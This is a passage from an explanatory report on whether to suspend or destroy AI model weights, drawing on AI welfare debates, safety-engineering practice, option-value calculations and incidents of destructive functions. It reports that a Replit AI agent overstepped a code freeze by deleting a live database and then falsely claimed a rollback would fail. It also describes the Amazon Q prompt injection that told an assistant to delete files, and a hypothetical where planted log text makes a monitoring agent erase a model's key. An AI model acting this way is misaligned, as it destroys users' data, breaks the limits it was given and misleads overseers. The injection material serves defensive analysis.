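Alexander and Simon's case for suspension goes further, because it rests on a right to continued existence for any future AI system that counts as a person. They don't think today's language models qualify. Courts balancing competing rights look for the least restrictive adequate measure, so a court would normally choose suspension over deletion, which would be comparable to the death penalty. In their proposed procedure, a trusted AI without rights would quickly suspend a dangerous system, and a board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because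 the suspended system couldn't speak for itself, an agent it had chosen beforehand would represent it.

Their argument depends on suspension being adequate. They write that a suspended system poses no risk to others, which is true of the stored copy. But a thief could copy the stored file and run it elsewhere, which is Häggström's reason for destroying it. If the guards can't keep the weights safe, suspension may no longer be adequate, and the same legal test could permit deletion. The disagreement is therefore largely about how secure storage can be.

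A further, philosophical objection is that keeping the weights may not keep anyone alive. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on a blog about digital minds, compares weights with DNA. If someone used your stored DNA to create a happy person with your genes, you wouldn't survive as that person. Unlike DNA, weights encode most of a model's psychology. But the essay argues that an exact double of you in a distant galaxy would also share your psychology, and you wouldn't survive just because the double did. If any part of an AI system has morally important interests, it might be the model running on one machine, or a single conversation spread across several machines, and storing the weights doesn't obviously preserve either.

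This objection weakens the welfare argument but doesn't refute it, because a restored model comes from the same file as the copies that once ran, while a distant double has no causal link to you. The essay also considers this difference, and points out that many copies run at once, so storing one may continue only that copy's history. Storage is at least cheap. The essay reports estimates of less than $100 a year for one copy of a recent Claude model, although these came from three chatbots. It also supports a general habit of avoiding irreversible actions, whatever turns out to be true about AI minds.

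Häggström accepts that a model's welfare deserves some precaution, but he rejects the idea of keeping weights so that models will behave better. He argues that if an AI might become dangerous without a particular policy, people should never have released it. *Model weight preservation* finds his worry about theft fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. But those exceptions would allow a company to destroy a model when it seemed most dangerous, which is also when a guarantee of survival would most help persuade the model to accept a shutdown.

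## Why do safety engineers prefer actions that can be undone, and when do they make exceptions?

Engineers had to choose between stopping a machine and destroying it long before AI. They usually stop it in a way they can reverse. A few safety devices destroy something on purpose, though, and the reasons for those exceptions are useful for testing whether destroying an AI model is justified.

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can't cause harm, and in a fail-safe design, failures lead to that state. For an overloaded circuit in a house, the safe state is no current. A fuse stops the current with a thin piece of metal that melts if the current is too high, and a circuit breaker does it with a switch that springs open. Afterward, someone has to replace the fuse but can just switch the breaker back on.

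Cars and electronic equipment still use fuses because they are small and cheap and have no moving parts that can stick. A fuse destroys itself, but its designer has confined the damage to a part that costs very little, and the wiring survives.

Switching a machine off doesn't always make it safe. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them and the train stops. But stopping an aircraft's engines in flight creates a new emergency. The power utility's model only advises control-room staff, so switching it off is safe as long as the staff can still run the grid without it.

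Reversible stops can also be dangerous. Someone who keeps resetting a breaker without looking for the fault can start a fire, so a good design makes restarting a separate decision.

### A stop that holds until someone resets it

The red emergency-stop button on factory machines works this way. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (third edition, 2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts, and that averts or reduces danger to people, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. The stop should therefore protect the machine as well as people.

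In outline, an emergency stop works like this:

1. Someone presses the button. It overrides everything else the machine is doing, except other protections such as the release of a trapped person.
2. The stop holds, and no start command works on the stopped operations.
3. Someone deliberately resets the button by hand.
4. The machine stays still until someone gives a separate command to start it.

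The previous edition (ISO, 2006) already required manual reset and a mechanical latch that keeps the button in. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the 2015 edition, the machine's instructions must also include a direction to inspect the machine before resetting it.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical side. A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL summarises its three categories of stop. Category 0 removes the power immediately, and the machine coasts to a stop. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then removes the power. Category 2 leaves the power on. According to JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. For the utility's model, the nearest equivalent of category 0 would be to cut the servers' power and lose the working state. Category 1 would be to finish or cancel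 any task in progress, save the state and then cut the power.

ISO also requires that the button be designed so that nobody has to consider the effects before pressing it. That is hard to achieve if the button destroys something valuable. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine will press a button that stops production for ten minutes, but might hesitate or go to find a manager if it would wreck a million-dollar machine. A control-room officer might do the same if stopping the utility's model meant losing it.

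The reversibility principle is that, among measures that would stop a harm, people should prefer one they can undo. This is an inference from practice, and neither ISO's general requirements for the emergency-stop function nor the parts of IEC 60204-1 that JVL reports state it. Rules about resetting a machine make sense only if the machine still works after it is stopped, but they don't cover cases where only a destructive measure would be effective.

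### What it is worth to wait and find out

Economists have a more general reason for preferring actions that can be undone. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that builds now can't get the land back, but one that waits can still build later, when it may know more about what the land is worth. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

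The same reasoning applies to a model that may be dangerous. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being safe, and is worth +100 to its operator and the public if it is safe and −200 if it isn't. The operator can run it, destroy it, or halt it until a test shows whether it is safe, which reduces the value by 5.

| Choice | If the model is safe (70%) | If it is dangerous (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
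| Run it | +100 | −200 | 10 |
| Destroy it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt it, then run it only if safe | +95 | −5 | 65 |

An operator who thought the only options were to run the model or destroy it would run it, for an expected value of 10. Halting it is worth 55 more. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calculates the quasi-option value as the value of keeping the option open with the new information minus the value of keeping it open without that information. Here that is 70 − 10 = 60, before subtracting the cost of halting. This equals the expected loss that the test allows the operator to avoid, a 30% chance of losing 200.

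More generally, let *p* be the probability that the model is safe, *G* the gain if it is, *L* the loss if it isn't, and *c* the cost of halting. Halting is worth *pG* − *c*. It beats destruction if *pG* > *c*, and running the model if (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. With the numbers above, halting is better than destruction unless *p* falls below 5%.

The example assumes a perfect test. If the test correctly identified 90% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones, halting would still be worth 63 − 6 − 5 = 52. If the test revealed nothing, the operator would run the model anyway and lose 5 to the delay. The OECD makes the same point about land, where delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

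The case for a reversible action also depends on how the operator learns. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives separately from the irreversible act from information that only the act can provide. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast, which strengthens the case for some drilling. Destroying a model, by contrast, provides no information about whether it was dangerous. An operator can learn something by examining a halted model's weights, but most tests involve running it. The operator would then need to run it somewhere isolated and count the risk of an escape during the test against halting.

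The risk of theft can make destruction better than halting. If *q* is the probability that someone steals the halted model and *D* is the average damage that would follow, halting is worth 65 − *qD*, so destruction is better once *qD*, the expected loss from theft, exceeds 65. With a 1% chance of theft, halting is still better if the damage would be 5,000 (65 − 50 = 15) but worse if it would be 10,000 (65 − 100 = −35). If the operator could spend 20 on better security to reduce the chance of theft to 0.1%, halting would be worth 65 − 20 − 10 = 35 even with damage of 10,000. The choice therefore depends, like Häggström's argument for destruction, on whether anyone can store the weights securely.

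In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher write that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which people should then weigh against its costs in the usual way. An irreversible act can therefore still be justified. Their result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have since found that it often fails when people choose how much to commit and the benefits don't rise in proportion. Destroying the only usable copy of a model is close to all-or-nothing, so this limit matters less here than in decisions such as how much to cut pollution.

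*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) provides some evidence that people reason this way. Its subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more later will take a less irreversible position now. The size of the effect varies a lot in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, a hundredfold difference in the harm a dangerous model would do may matter more than how the operator values delay.

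Some losses are also hard to put on this scale. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two meanings of the word, the loss of future options and the loss of something unique. A power utility that destroys its model loses options, but it can probably fine-tune a similar one. A researcher who wanted to know why that particular model failed has lost something that no replacement can provide. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to keep things as they are while they gather information. In the example, that premium is the 5 that it costs to halt the model.

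AI researchers have built a similar preference into agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising an agent for putting situations out of reach that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing:

penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R₀*(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0)

The sum covers all *N* possible situations *s*. *R*(*s*) measures how easily the agent can now reach *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1, and *R₀*(*s*) is the same measure if it had done nothing. Suppose there are only four situations, because the utility's model can be on or off and a power line can be open or closed, and the agent could originally reach all of them. Shutting the model down leaves all four reachable, so the penalty is 0, ignoring small penalties for delay. Erasing the only key makes the two with the model on unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 =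 0.5. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the lost situations were desirable, so a designer still has to weigh it against the harm the agent is trying to prevent.

### Four devices that do damage on purpose

**Saw brakes.** A table saw's blade keeps spinning for several seconds after the motor stops, far too long to protect a hand touching it. *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* describes a saw sold by SawStop that puts a small voltage on the blade, detects the change in current when skin touches it, and jams an aluminium lock into the teeth. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds. At 4,000 turns a minute, that is at most about a third of a turn, and the user gets a small cut instead of an amputation.

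When a table saw's safety brake fires, it ruins the blade, and both the blade and the brake cartridge have to be replaced. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* puts a new blade at $60 to $80 and a new cartridge at $95 or more. The institute is a trade group critical of a plan to make such systems mandatory. Almost anyone would pay that much to keep a finger, but owners also pay it when damp wood or a hidden nail triggers the brake.

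Even this modest cost has been controversial. According to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the rule would have prevented or reduced the severity of more than 49,000 treated injuries a year. The article also reports that cost and patent disputes had limited use of the technology. Bosch sold a saw, the REAXX, that protected users without ruining the blade by dropping it below the table. Engineers may therefore need an exception to the reversibility principle only until someone invents an equally fast device that does less damage.

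A nuclear reactor's normal emergency stop pushes control rods into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Operators can pull the rods out again later. Boiling water reactors, a common type, also have a tank of boron solution that operators can pump into the reactor to absorb neutrons. *Standby Liquid Control System* (2011), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that the rods stop a reactor in seconds, while injecting enough boron takes up to 10 minutes.

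The boron is there in case the control rods don't go in. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 28 June 1980, operators triggered the rods at 30% power before planned maintenance, and 76 of the 185 failed to insert fully, all on one side of the core. The NRC traced the failure to too much water in the volume that receives water from the rods' drive system. A backup can cover a fault that disables many rods together only if it works differently from the rods. The NRC's *Standby Liquid Control System (BWR)*, part of its guide for reviewing reactor designs, describes boron injection as independent of the rod drives. US federal regulations (eCFR) require every boiling water reactor to have a boron injection system.

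An operator starts the boron injection system by turning a key in a switch. One pump starts, and small explosive charges in two valves cut through the metal plugs that normally keep the boron out of the reactor. Either valve is enough on its own. Afterwards, the plant has to replace the valve parts and remove the boron from its water. According to the manual, demineralisers (filters that remove dissolved substances) don't do this effectively. The plant loses those parts and a period of production but keeps the reactor, because the core survives.

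Engineers can also check these one-shot valves without firing them. A current of about 3 milliamps, far below the minimum of 2 amps needed to fire a valve, passes through each firing circuit and keeps a lamp lit in the control room. If the circuit breaks, the lamp goes out and an alarm sounds. Once in each operating cycle, with the reactor shut down, staff test the system more fully by pumping plain water through it.

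When a rocket leaves its planned course, a safety officer on the ground or an onboard computer can trigger its flight termination system, which often uses explosive charges to split open the fuel tanks or motor casing. This sacrifices the rocket and its cargo to protect people on the ground, who might otherwise be hit by an intact vehicle full of propellant.

Some flight termination systems only switch off the engines, which is sometimes enough. But a rocket has no safe state in mid-air. One that loses thrust at 1 kilometre per second while climbing at 45 degrees would travel about another 100 kilometres, ignoring air resistance. Solid-fuel motors are also very hard to stop once lit. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two solid-fuel boosters kept flying until a safety officer sent the command to destroy them.

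A rocket that is badly off course is normally lost already, so destroying it sacrifices little. The destruction isn't always prompt. On the first test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the destruct charges fired, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up.

Many US nuclear weapons have coded locks called permissive action links, which prevent anyone without the code from arming them. The lock is reversible and is all the guards need under normal conditions. Some weapons also have a command-disable feature, which lets staff ruin essential components without causing a nuclear explosion. It is meant for when attackers are about to capture the weapon.

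The nuclear weapon is already locked, but attackers who hold it can work on the lock for as long as they like and may eventually defeat it. Disabling the weapon denies it to them, though the government also loses a working weapon, which it may be able to repair or replace. The attackers would still have the nuclear material. Governments keep most details of disablement secret, so outsiders can't judge how well it would work.

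### Which of the reasons apply to software

In all four cases, the loss is small compared with the harm, or the device destroys something that was probably lost anyway. The cases differ in why an ordinary stop was rejected. The table compares them with erasing the key to a model's weights.

| Condition | Saw brake | Boron injection | Flight termination | Weapon disablement | Erasing a model's key |
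|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary stop is too slow | Yes | No | Yes | No | Almost never |
| An ordinary stop may fail, or someone may undo it | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the weights are hard to guard |
| The loss is small beside the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for some models |
| The action reaches the whole danger | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Only if no readable copy exists elsewhere |

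Speed is the weakest argument for destroying software. A spinning blade or a falling rocket keeps moving after it is shut off, but a program stops as soon as its processors lose power. Erasing an encryption key is no faster than cutting the power, and it doesn't stop a model that is already in memory.

The possibility that a normal stop will fail is a stronger argument for self-destruction, but it mostly supports having a second way to stop the system. If the normal command to shut down the servers fails, the lesson of Browns Ferry is to have a backup that doesn't share the same fault, such as a manual power switch. That backup can be crude and inconvenient without being destructive. Its value depends on how independent it is, since two commands that pass through the same faulty software will probably fail together.

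Weapon disablement is the closest match to self-destruction in AI systems. A thief with the utility's encrypted weights is like someone who has captured a locked weapon and has time to defeat the lock. However, attackers can copy weights for free, which they can't do with a captured warhead. The owner of a model also may not know how many readable copies exist, whereas a government can count its warheads.

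The loss from destroying a model also varies more than in the physical cases. A saw blade costs about the same for everyone, and shops keep spares. Losing a fine-tuned model might set the utility back a few weeks, while losing an original model that cost $50 million to train could bankrupt a small developer. A misbehaving model can also usually be saved, unlike a rocket heading for a town. Its fault may come from a bad sensor or a wrong instruction that engineers can correct in an afternoon.

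A designer can reduce the loss by confining the damage to a part that is easy to replace, as a fuse does. The utility could destroy only the copy at the site under attack, if the backup elsewhere has its own key. But the backup gives a thief a second target, so this works only if the backup site is much harder to break into than the first.

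## How do bugs and attackers set off destructive functions?

A destructive function runs whenever something satisfies its trigger, whether or not there is an emergency. No public report describes a deployed AI model destroyed by its own fail-safe. Few operators seem to have built such a mechanism, and an operator that lost a model this way might not announce it. The evidence therefore comes from digital wallets, phones, modems and other systems that people can erase or disable with a command. These cases show how destructive functions go wrong but not how often, because nobody counts the ones that are never triggered.

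### The Parity wallet freeze

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns a digital currency named ether. The blockchain also stores small programs, known as smart contracts, that anyone on the network can run. The software company Parity Technologies offered free wallets that were smart contracts. Several people had to approve each payment from one of these wallets, so a single thief or dishonest colleague couldn't empty it.

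Parity had split its wallet software in two, according to a law firm's analysis (Proskauer, 2017). Each customer had a stub, a contract with very little code. The stub called a library contract, shared by all the wallets, to do almost anything, including make a payment. Parity had put the library on the blockchain on 20 July 2017 to fix a bug that thieves had used the day before to steal more than $30 million in ether.

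The library contained a function that could delete it. According to Parity's review, which the security company Sophos quotes, the developers had made as few changes as possible when adapting an older wallet that outside experts had audited. The older wallet needed an owner, who could retire it by destroying it. The library kept both features, although neither was useful in a shared library.

A new wallet has to run an initialisation function once, to record who owns it. Parity never ran this function on the library, so anyone could still claim ownership. In November 2017, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub called devops199 did so:

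1. The user called the initialisation function and became the library's owner.
2. The user called the kill function, which only an owner could use.
3. The network deleted the library's code.
4. The stubs went on calling the library's address, where there was no longer any code to run.

"I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in *anyone can kill your contract*, a bug report on GitHub. Whether or not this was an accident, the design allowed a stranger to do it. The user also noticed that the ownership check on any of the wallets now returned "true" for every address. Still, nobody could move any money, because the code for making payments was gone.

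Finance Magnates put the number of affected users at 587, and Brave New Coin put the amount frozen at 513,000 ether. The frozen ether was worth more than $150 million at the time.

The wallets' multiple-approval rule applied only to commands sent through the wallets. The library had its own rule, which one stranger could satisfy. A similar gap could exist at a power utility that requires two of three officers to approve erasing its model's key. Security devices commonly have a factory reset, which also erases their keys. If a technician can run the reset alone, that technician can erase the key without the officers' approval.

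The audit didn't prevent the mistake because it covered the older design, in which the kill function could destroy only one customer's wallet. The function became much more dangerous when the developers moved it into code that hundreds of wallets shared. Proskauer reports that a GitHub user had pointed out the problem in early August and recommended running the initialisation function. Parity did not act on the warning. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, warned against making any contract destructible if it receives ether.

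### Why nobody could restore the library

The kill function left intact all the information people needed. Anyone could still download the library's source code, and the blockchain still recorded the ether. But each stub had the library's address built in, and its owners couldn't point it to another. Publishing an identical library at a new address therefore wouldn't have helped any customers, and under Ethereum's rules, no one could put code back at the old address.

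An AI operator could make the same mistake by keeping a perfect backup of a model but building its servers to run only files that one security device has unlocked. If the device were lost, the backup would survive, but the servers would not run it.

According to Proskauer, the only complete remedy was a hard fork, a change that takes effect only if the people who run the network agree to adopt it. Ethereum had made one in 2016 after a thief drained an investment fund called the DAO. Those who rejected that change kept the old record, which continues as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic.

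In December 2017, Parity proposed four versions of a rule that would let people revive destroyed contracts. Hacking Distributed (2017), a blog on the security of such systems, objected because other users relied on destruction being permanent. Suppose an exchange's operator uses its emergency kill function during an attack. Some customers' software may keep sending money to the destroyed contract. Under the existing rules, that money would be stuck, but under Parity's proposal, whoever had created the contract could put a new program at the same address and take it.

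Hacking Distributed also described a working service, Town Crier, that supplied smart contracts with data from the outside world. It had a permanent kill switch in case someone broke into the secure hardware it relied on. Customers could accept this because the worst the switch could do was cut off their data. An operator who could revive the contract with different code could send them false data under a name they trusted.

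Besides protecting against theft, permanent destruction prevents anyone from restoring a system in an altered form. An AI model's operator can get much the same assurance without destroying anything by checking that the hash of a restored file matches one recorded before the shutdown.

A narrower proposal, *EIP-999*, followed in 2018. It would have restored only this library, in a version that nobody could claim or destroy. Brave New Coin describes a fierce dispute over whether anyone should alter the blockchain to recover lost funds, and whether a rescue would encourage carelessness. Parity said it did not intend to split the network. Ethereum never adopted the proposal, and the ether is still frozen. The repair was easy to write but useless without the agreement of a large and divided group of strangers, so the loss was irreversible for the wallets' owners.

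### How Ethereum restricted the function

Ethereum has since removed most of the destructive power of its SELFDESTRUCT instruction. Under the Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-6780*, the instruction still sends a contract's ether to a chosen address, but it deletes the contract's code and data only if the contract was created in the same transaction. *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you* (2024) attributes the change to the Dencun upgrade. If the new rule had applied in 2017, the kill function would have left the library's code in place and the wallets would have kept working.

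The stated reason for the proposal is that a planned change to the way Ethereum stores its records would make it hard to find and delete every part of a contract, so the proposal should not be read as a verdict on the Parity case. But it also found "no strong reasons" to use the instruction and strongly discouraged it in new contracts. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) would go further by removing the last cases in which the instruction can destroy ether, a feature it describes as almost completely unused.

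Even this restriction broke a method some programmers had used to upgrade their existing contracts, which was to destroy them and put new versions at the same address. Removing a destructive function can break systems that other people have built on it.

### Apple's Error 53

By early 2015, some iPhones and iPads had begun to stop working when their owners tried to update them or restore their factory settings through a computer. iTunes, Apple's software for managing the devices, displayed "Error 53". Fleishman (2018), in *Australia Fines Apple Millions for Refusing To Repair Bricked iPhones*, connects the fault to repairs by firms other than Apple. Some repairs replaced or disturbed the part containing the fingerprint sensor, and the sensor could then become "unpaired" from the phone. Pairing is a security feature meant to stop a thief from getting in by fitting a rigged sensor.

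The trigger responded to a repair the same way it did to an attack. A repaired phone could work normally until its owner next updated it. Apple said the error came from a factory test that should never have affected customers (MacRumors, 2018).

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Apple Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018), Apple released an update on 19 February 2016 that disabled the feature responsible and got the devices working again. The fault had affected about 5,000 people in Australia. Their phones were recoverable because they had no physical damage from the fault and could still receive new software from a computer, and because Apple was willing to write that software.

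Before then, many owners had reason to think the loss was permanent. Apple's staff had in effect told at least 275 Australians that the company wouldn't fix the fault for free if someone else had repaired the device. The court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million for misleading customers about their rights, not for the fault itself. Although Apple could reverse the damage at any time, owners had to pay or wait for Apple to act.

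Tamper sensors on AI hardware could also mistake a technician's replacement of a part for tampering. An update like Apple's would help only if the tamper response had locked the hardware without destroying anything.

### The database that an AI agent deleted

A tool can also be destructive without a self-destruct function. Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for users. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable.

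The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's permission to delete, so it worked only as long as the agent followed it. Masad's remedies included automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that a mistake in one wouldn't affect the other.

After the deletion, the agent produced a false message that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data because the platform had kept earlier checkpoints that the deletion didn't reach. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

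An operator who believes a false report of permanent loss may pay for unnecessary retraining, or reuse a disk that still holds the missing weights. Operators should therefore check the storage and backups before believing such a report. The agent also generated text saying that it had panicked. Such explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong, especially from a system that had just been wrong about the rollback.

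### An insider's kill switch

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. He wrote code that crashed servers by endlessly creating new tasks, and he deleted colleagues' profile files.

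Lu also installed a program that would lock everyone out if his account was no longer active in the company's staff directory. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". The lockout began on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in August 2025.

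The program worked like a system that expires unless someone renews it, with Lu's active account as the renewal signal. The company set it off by closing his account, a normal security measure that employers are supposed to take when they send someone home and that doesn't look like an attack.

Because the kill switch blocked access instead of erasing data, the company could let people back in once it had dealt with the code. An engineer who maintains a model's self-destruction mechanism could do more harm with less work, because the mechanism can already erase the key and the engineer would only need to add a condition to its trigger. In a program with thousands of lines, that condition might look like an ordinary check.

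### Stolen administrator access

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe lost their connection. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that an attacker got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that staff used to manage it. From there, the attacker sent management commands to many home modems at once. The commands were legitimate, but they overwrote important data in the modems' memory, which left them unable to connect.

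Viasat found no damage to the electronics and concluded that a factory reset would fully restore the modems. It still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by the end of March. Viasat sent some modems a repair over the air, but where that wasn't enough, it considered a new modem the quickest solution. Modems that couldn't get online couldn't download a repair, and the faulty ones were spread across homes in many countries.

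The same problem could affect a company with 100,000 AI accelerators. If a mistaken command meant that a technician had to reset each one by hand, any single chip could be restored, but restoring the whole fleet might take months. Viasat lost less than it could have because the attacker reached only one section of its network. Customers in other sections, including the government users whom Viasat served directly, kept their service.

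A more recent attack may have used remote wiping, which companies rely on to protect data when someone loses a device. Stryker, an American manufacturer of medical equipment, lost much of its internal Microsoft system on 11 March 2026. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, cites an anonymous source who believed that the attackers had ordered every connected device to wipe itself through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their employees' computers and phones.

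The number of devices wiped is uncertain. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, reports tens of thousands. The trade publication MassDevice (2026) cites the attackers' claim to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, but attackers have a reason to exaggerate.

An alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), indirectly supports the anonymous account. A week after the attack, CISA warned organisations about the misuse of legitimate device-management software and advised them to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert. A mass wipe through Intune is therefore likely, but the attackers are the only source for the higher figure.

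Stryker at first reported no malware. On 23 March it disclosed that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, but said the file couldn't spread. If they did use Intune, they could do the damage through Stryker's own management system and didn't need destructive malware.

All of Stryker's manufacturing was running again by 9 April, according to MassDevice. A company can erase and reinstall a laptop without losing much if it keeps the important files elsewhere. Employees may have fared worse, as KrebsOnSecurity repeats a newspaper's report that people who had Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones lost the contents. Phone owners normally control remote wiping, as Nvidia's security chief pointed out. But if the reports are right, Stryker employees had given that control to their employer, and the attackers took it over.

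### Malicious instructions for an AI assistant

An attacker who can influence an AI agent may be able to destroy a user's data without stealing a password. In July 2025, someone exploited a badly restricted access token to add a prompt to the code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. The prompt contained instructions, in plain English, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then published the altered version as an official update to its extension for a popular code editor.

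Amazon's review had let the prompt through, but the company found that the attack had failed because of a syntax error in the attacker's code, and that no customer had lost anything. It withdrew the release and issued a clean one. The extension had been downloaded nearly a million times in total, although far fewer people would have installed that version.

The prompt relied on the assistant to work out the commands and on the permissions users had given the assistant, so unlike ordinary destructive malware, it didn't have to contain code for deleting each kind of resource. Suppose the power utility lets an AI agent monitor its model and order the security device to erase the key when the model behaves dangerously. Anyone who can put text into the logs the agent reads might be able to make it give that order. The device would accept the order as a valid command from an authorised source.

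### Attacks on the safety equipment

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These separate computers monitor conditions such as pressure and temperature and shut the plant down if the conditions become dangerous. The intruders installed software, which researchers later named Triton, that could change the controllers' programs.

FireEye, the security company that first described the attack publicly, concluded that the intruders had set off a shutdown by accident while trying to gain the ability to cause physical damage. The controllers' processors checked one another's work, and when a check failed, the controllers went into their safe state and the plant stopped.

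If the intruders had quietly disabled the controllers, a later fault could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The false trigger probably protected the plant, and the only immediate harm was lost production. If the safe state had involved destroying the equipment, the clumsy attempt to disable the mechanism would have triggered that destruction.

An attacker can block a self-destruction mechanism to keep a dangerous model running, or trigger it to destroy a useful one. Making the mechanism respond to any sign of interference helps against blocking but makes triggering easier, because the attacker only has to let the interference be detected.

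Reversible shutdowns also had a drawback at the plant. It had two emergency shutdowns, a couple of months apart, and after the first, the operators restarted without discovering that the intruders were still in the network. A mechanism that destroyed the controllers would have interrupted the attack, but it would have caused large losses and left the intruders with access to the rest of the network. Properly investigating the first shutdown would have been a better way to stop them.

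### The same operation as ransomware

Ransomware encrypts the victim's files with a random key, then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key and erases the original. Only the attacker's private key can reverse the process. A self-encrypting fail-safe also encrypts the files and erases the key, and it leaves the disk looking the same, but it saves no copy of the key, so no one can recover the files.

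| What encrypted the files | Who can decrypt them afterwards |
|---|---|
| A lock whose key the operator keeps | The operator |
| A lock whose key a supplier holds | The supplier, and the operator if the supplier agrees |
| Ransomware | The attacker, and the victim if the attacker provides a working key |
| A self-encrypting fail-safe | Nobody, if it erased every copy of the key |
| NotPetya | In practice, nobody |

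NotPetya, which spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, was a destructive attack disguised as ransomware. It demanded $300 from each victim, but the identification code it displayed was random, so the attackers couldn't have used it to work out the victim's key.

Victims can't tell by inspecting the disk whether the attacker can still decrypt their files. If a single key encrypts a model's weights, the operator can pick a small piece of the file at random and ask the attacker to decrypt it. Success is good evidence that the key, or a readable copy of the weights, still exists, but the attacker may still not hand either over after payment. If many files have separate keys, decrypting one is little evidence that the others can be recovered.

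A built-in self-destruction mechanism could also make an attacker's work faster. Ordinary ransomware has to encrypt the data itself, which takes several minutes for a terabyte of weights. In that time, staff might notice the heavy disk activity and cut the power. If the operator has already encrypted the weights and built a command to erase the key, the attacker only has to copy the key and send the command. Many security devices do not release their keys in readable form, which can prevent an intruder from copying the keys but does not prevent an intruder from erasing them.

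### Extortion by threat

An attacker who gains control of a self-destruction mechanism can demand money without triggering it. A ransomware attacker can still sell the decryption key after encrypting the files, but an operator has no reason to pay once the attacker has destroyed the only key to the model. The attacker therefore has to convince the operator that the threat is real without carrying it out.

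Let *L* be the operator's loss if the model is destroyed, *a* the probability that the attacker will destroy it if the operator refuses to pay, and *b* the probability that the attacker will destroy it even after payment. Paying a demand of *M* reduces the operator's expected loss if

(*a* − *b*)*L* > *M*

Suppose a small developer's model would cost $50 million to replace, *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%. On this calculation alone, the developer would gain by paying anything up to $10 million. If the developer had a backup with a separate key, the attack would cause only a $1 million outage, and the limit would fall to $200,000. Replacing the destructive action with a lock would have a similar effect. The calculation leaves out the law, which may forbid the payment, and the likelihood that paying will encourage further demands. The attacker could also return later, because payment doesn't remove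 access to the trigger.

The threat may come from a supplier instead of a criminal. In 1990, the software company Logisticon dialled into the cosmetics firm Revlon's computers during a payment dispute and disabled the software that ran Revlon's warehouses. Revlon sued, and the companies settled. A supplier that sends the renewal messages for an AI model has similar power over its customer. If a missed renewal erases the key, the customer could lose the whole model over a disputed invoice.

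### Destruction to remove evidence

Some attackers destroy data because of what it could reveal about them. Davis Lu deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return his company laptop. His search history survived the deletion and became part of the case against him. The Department of Justice says that he had searched online for ways to hide running processes and delete files quickly, and treats this as a sign that he meant to obstruct colleagues who were trying to fix the damage.

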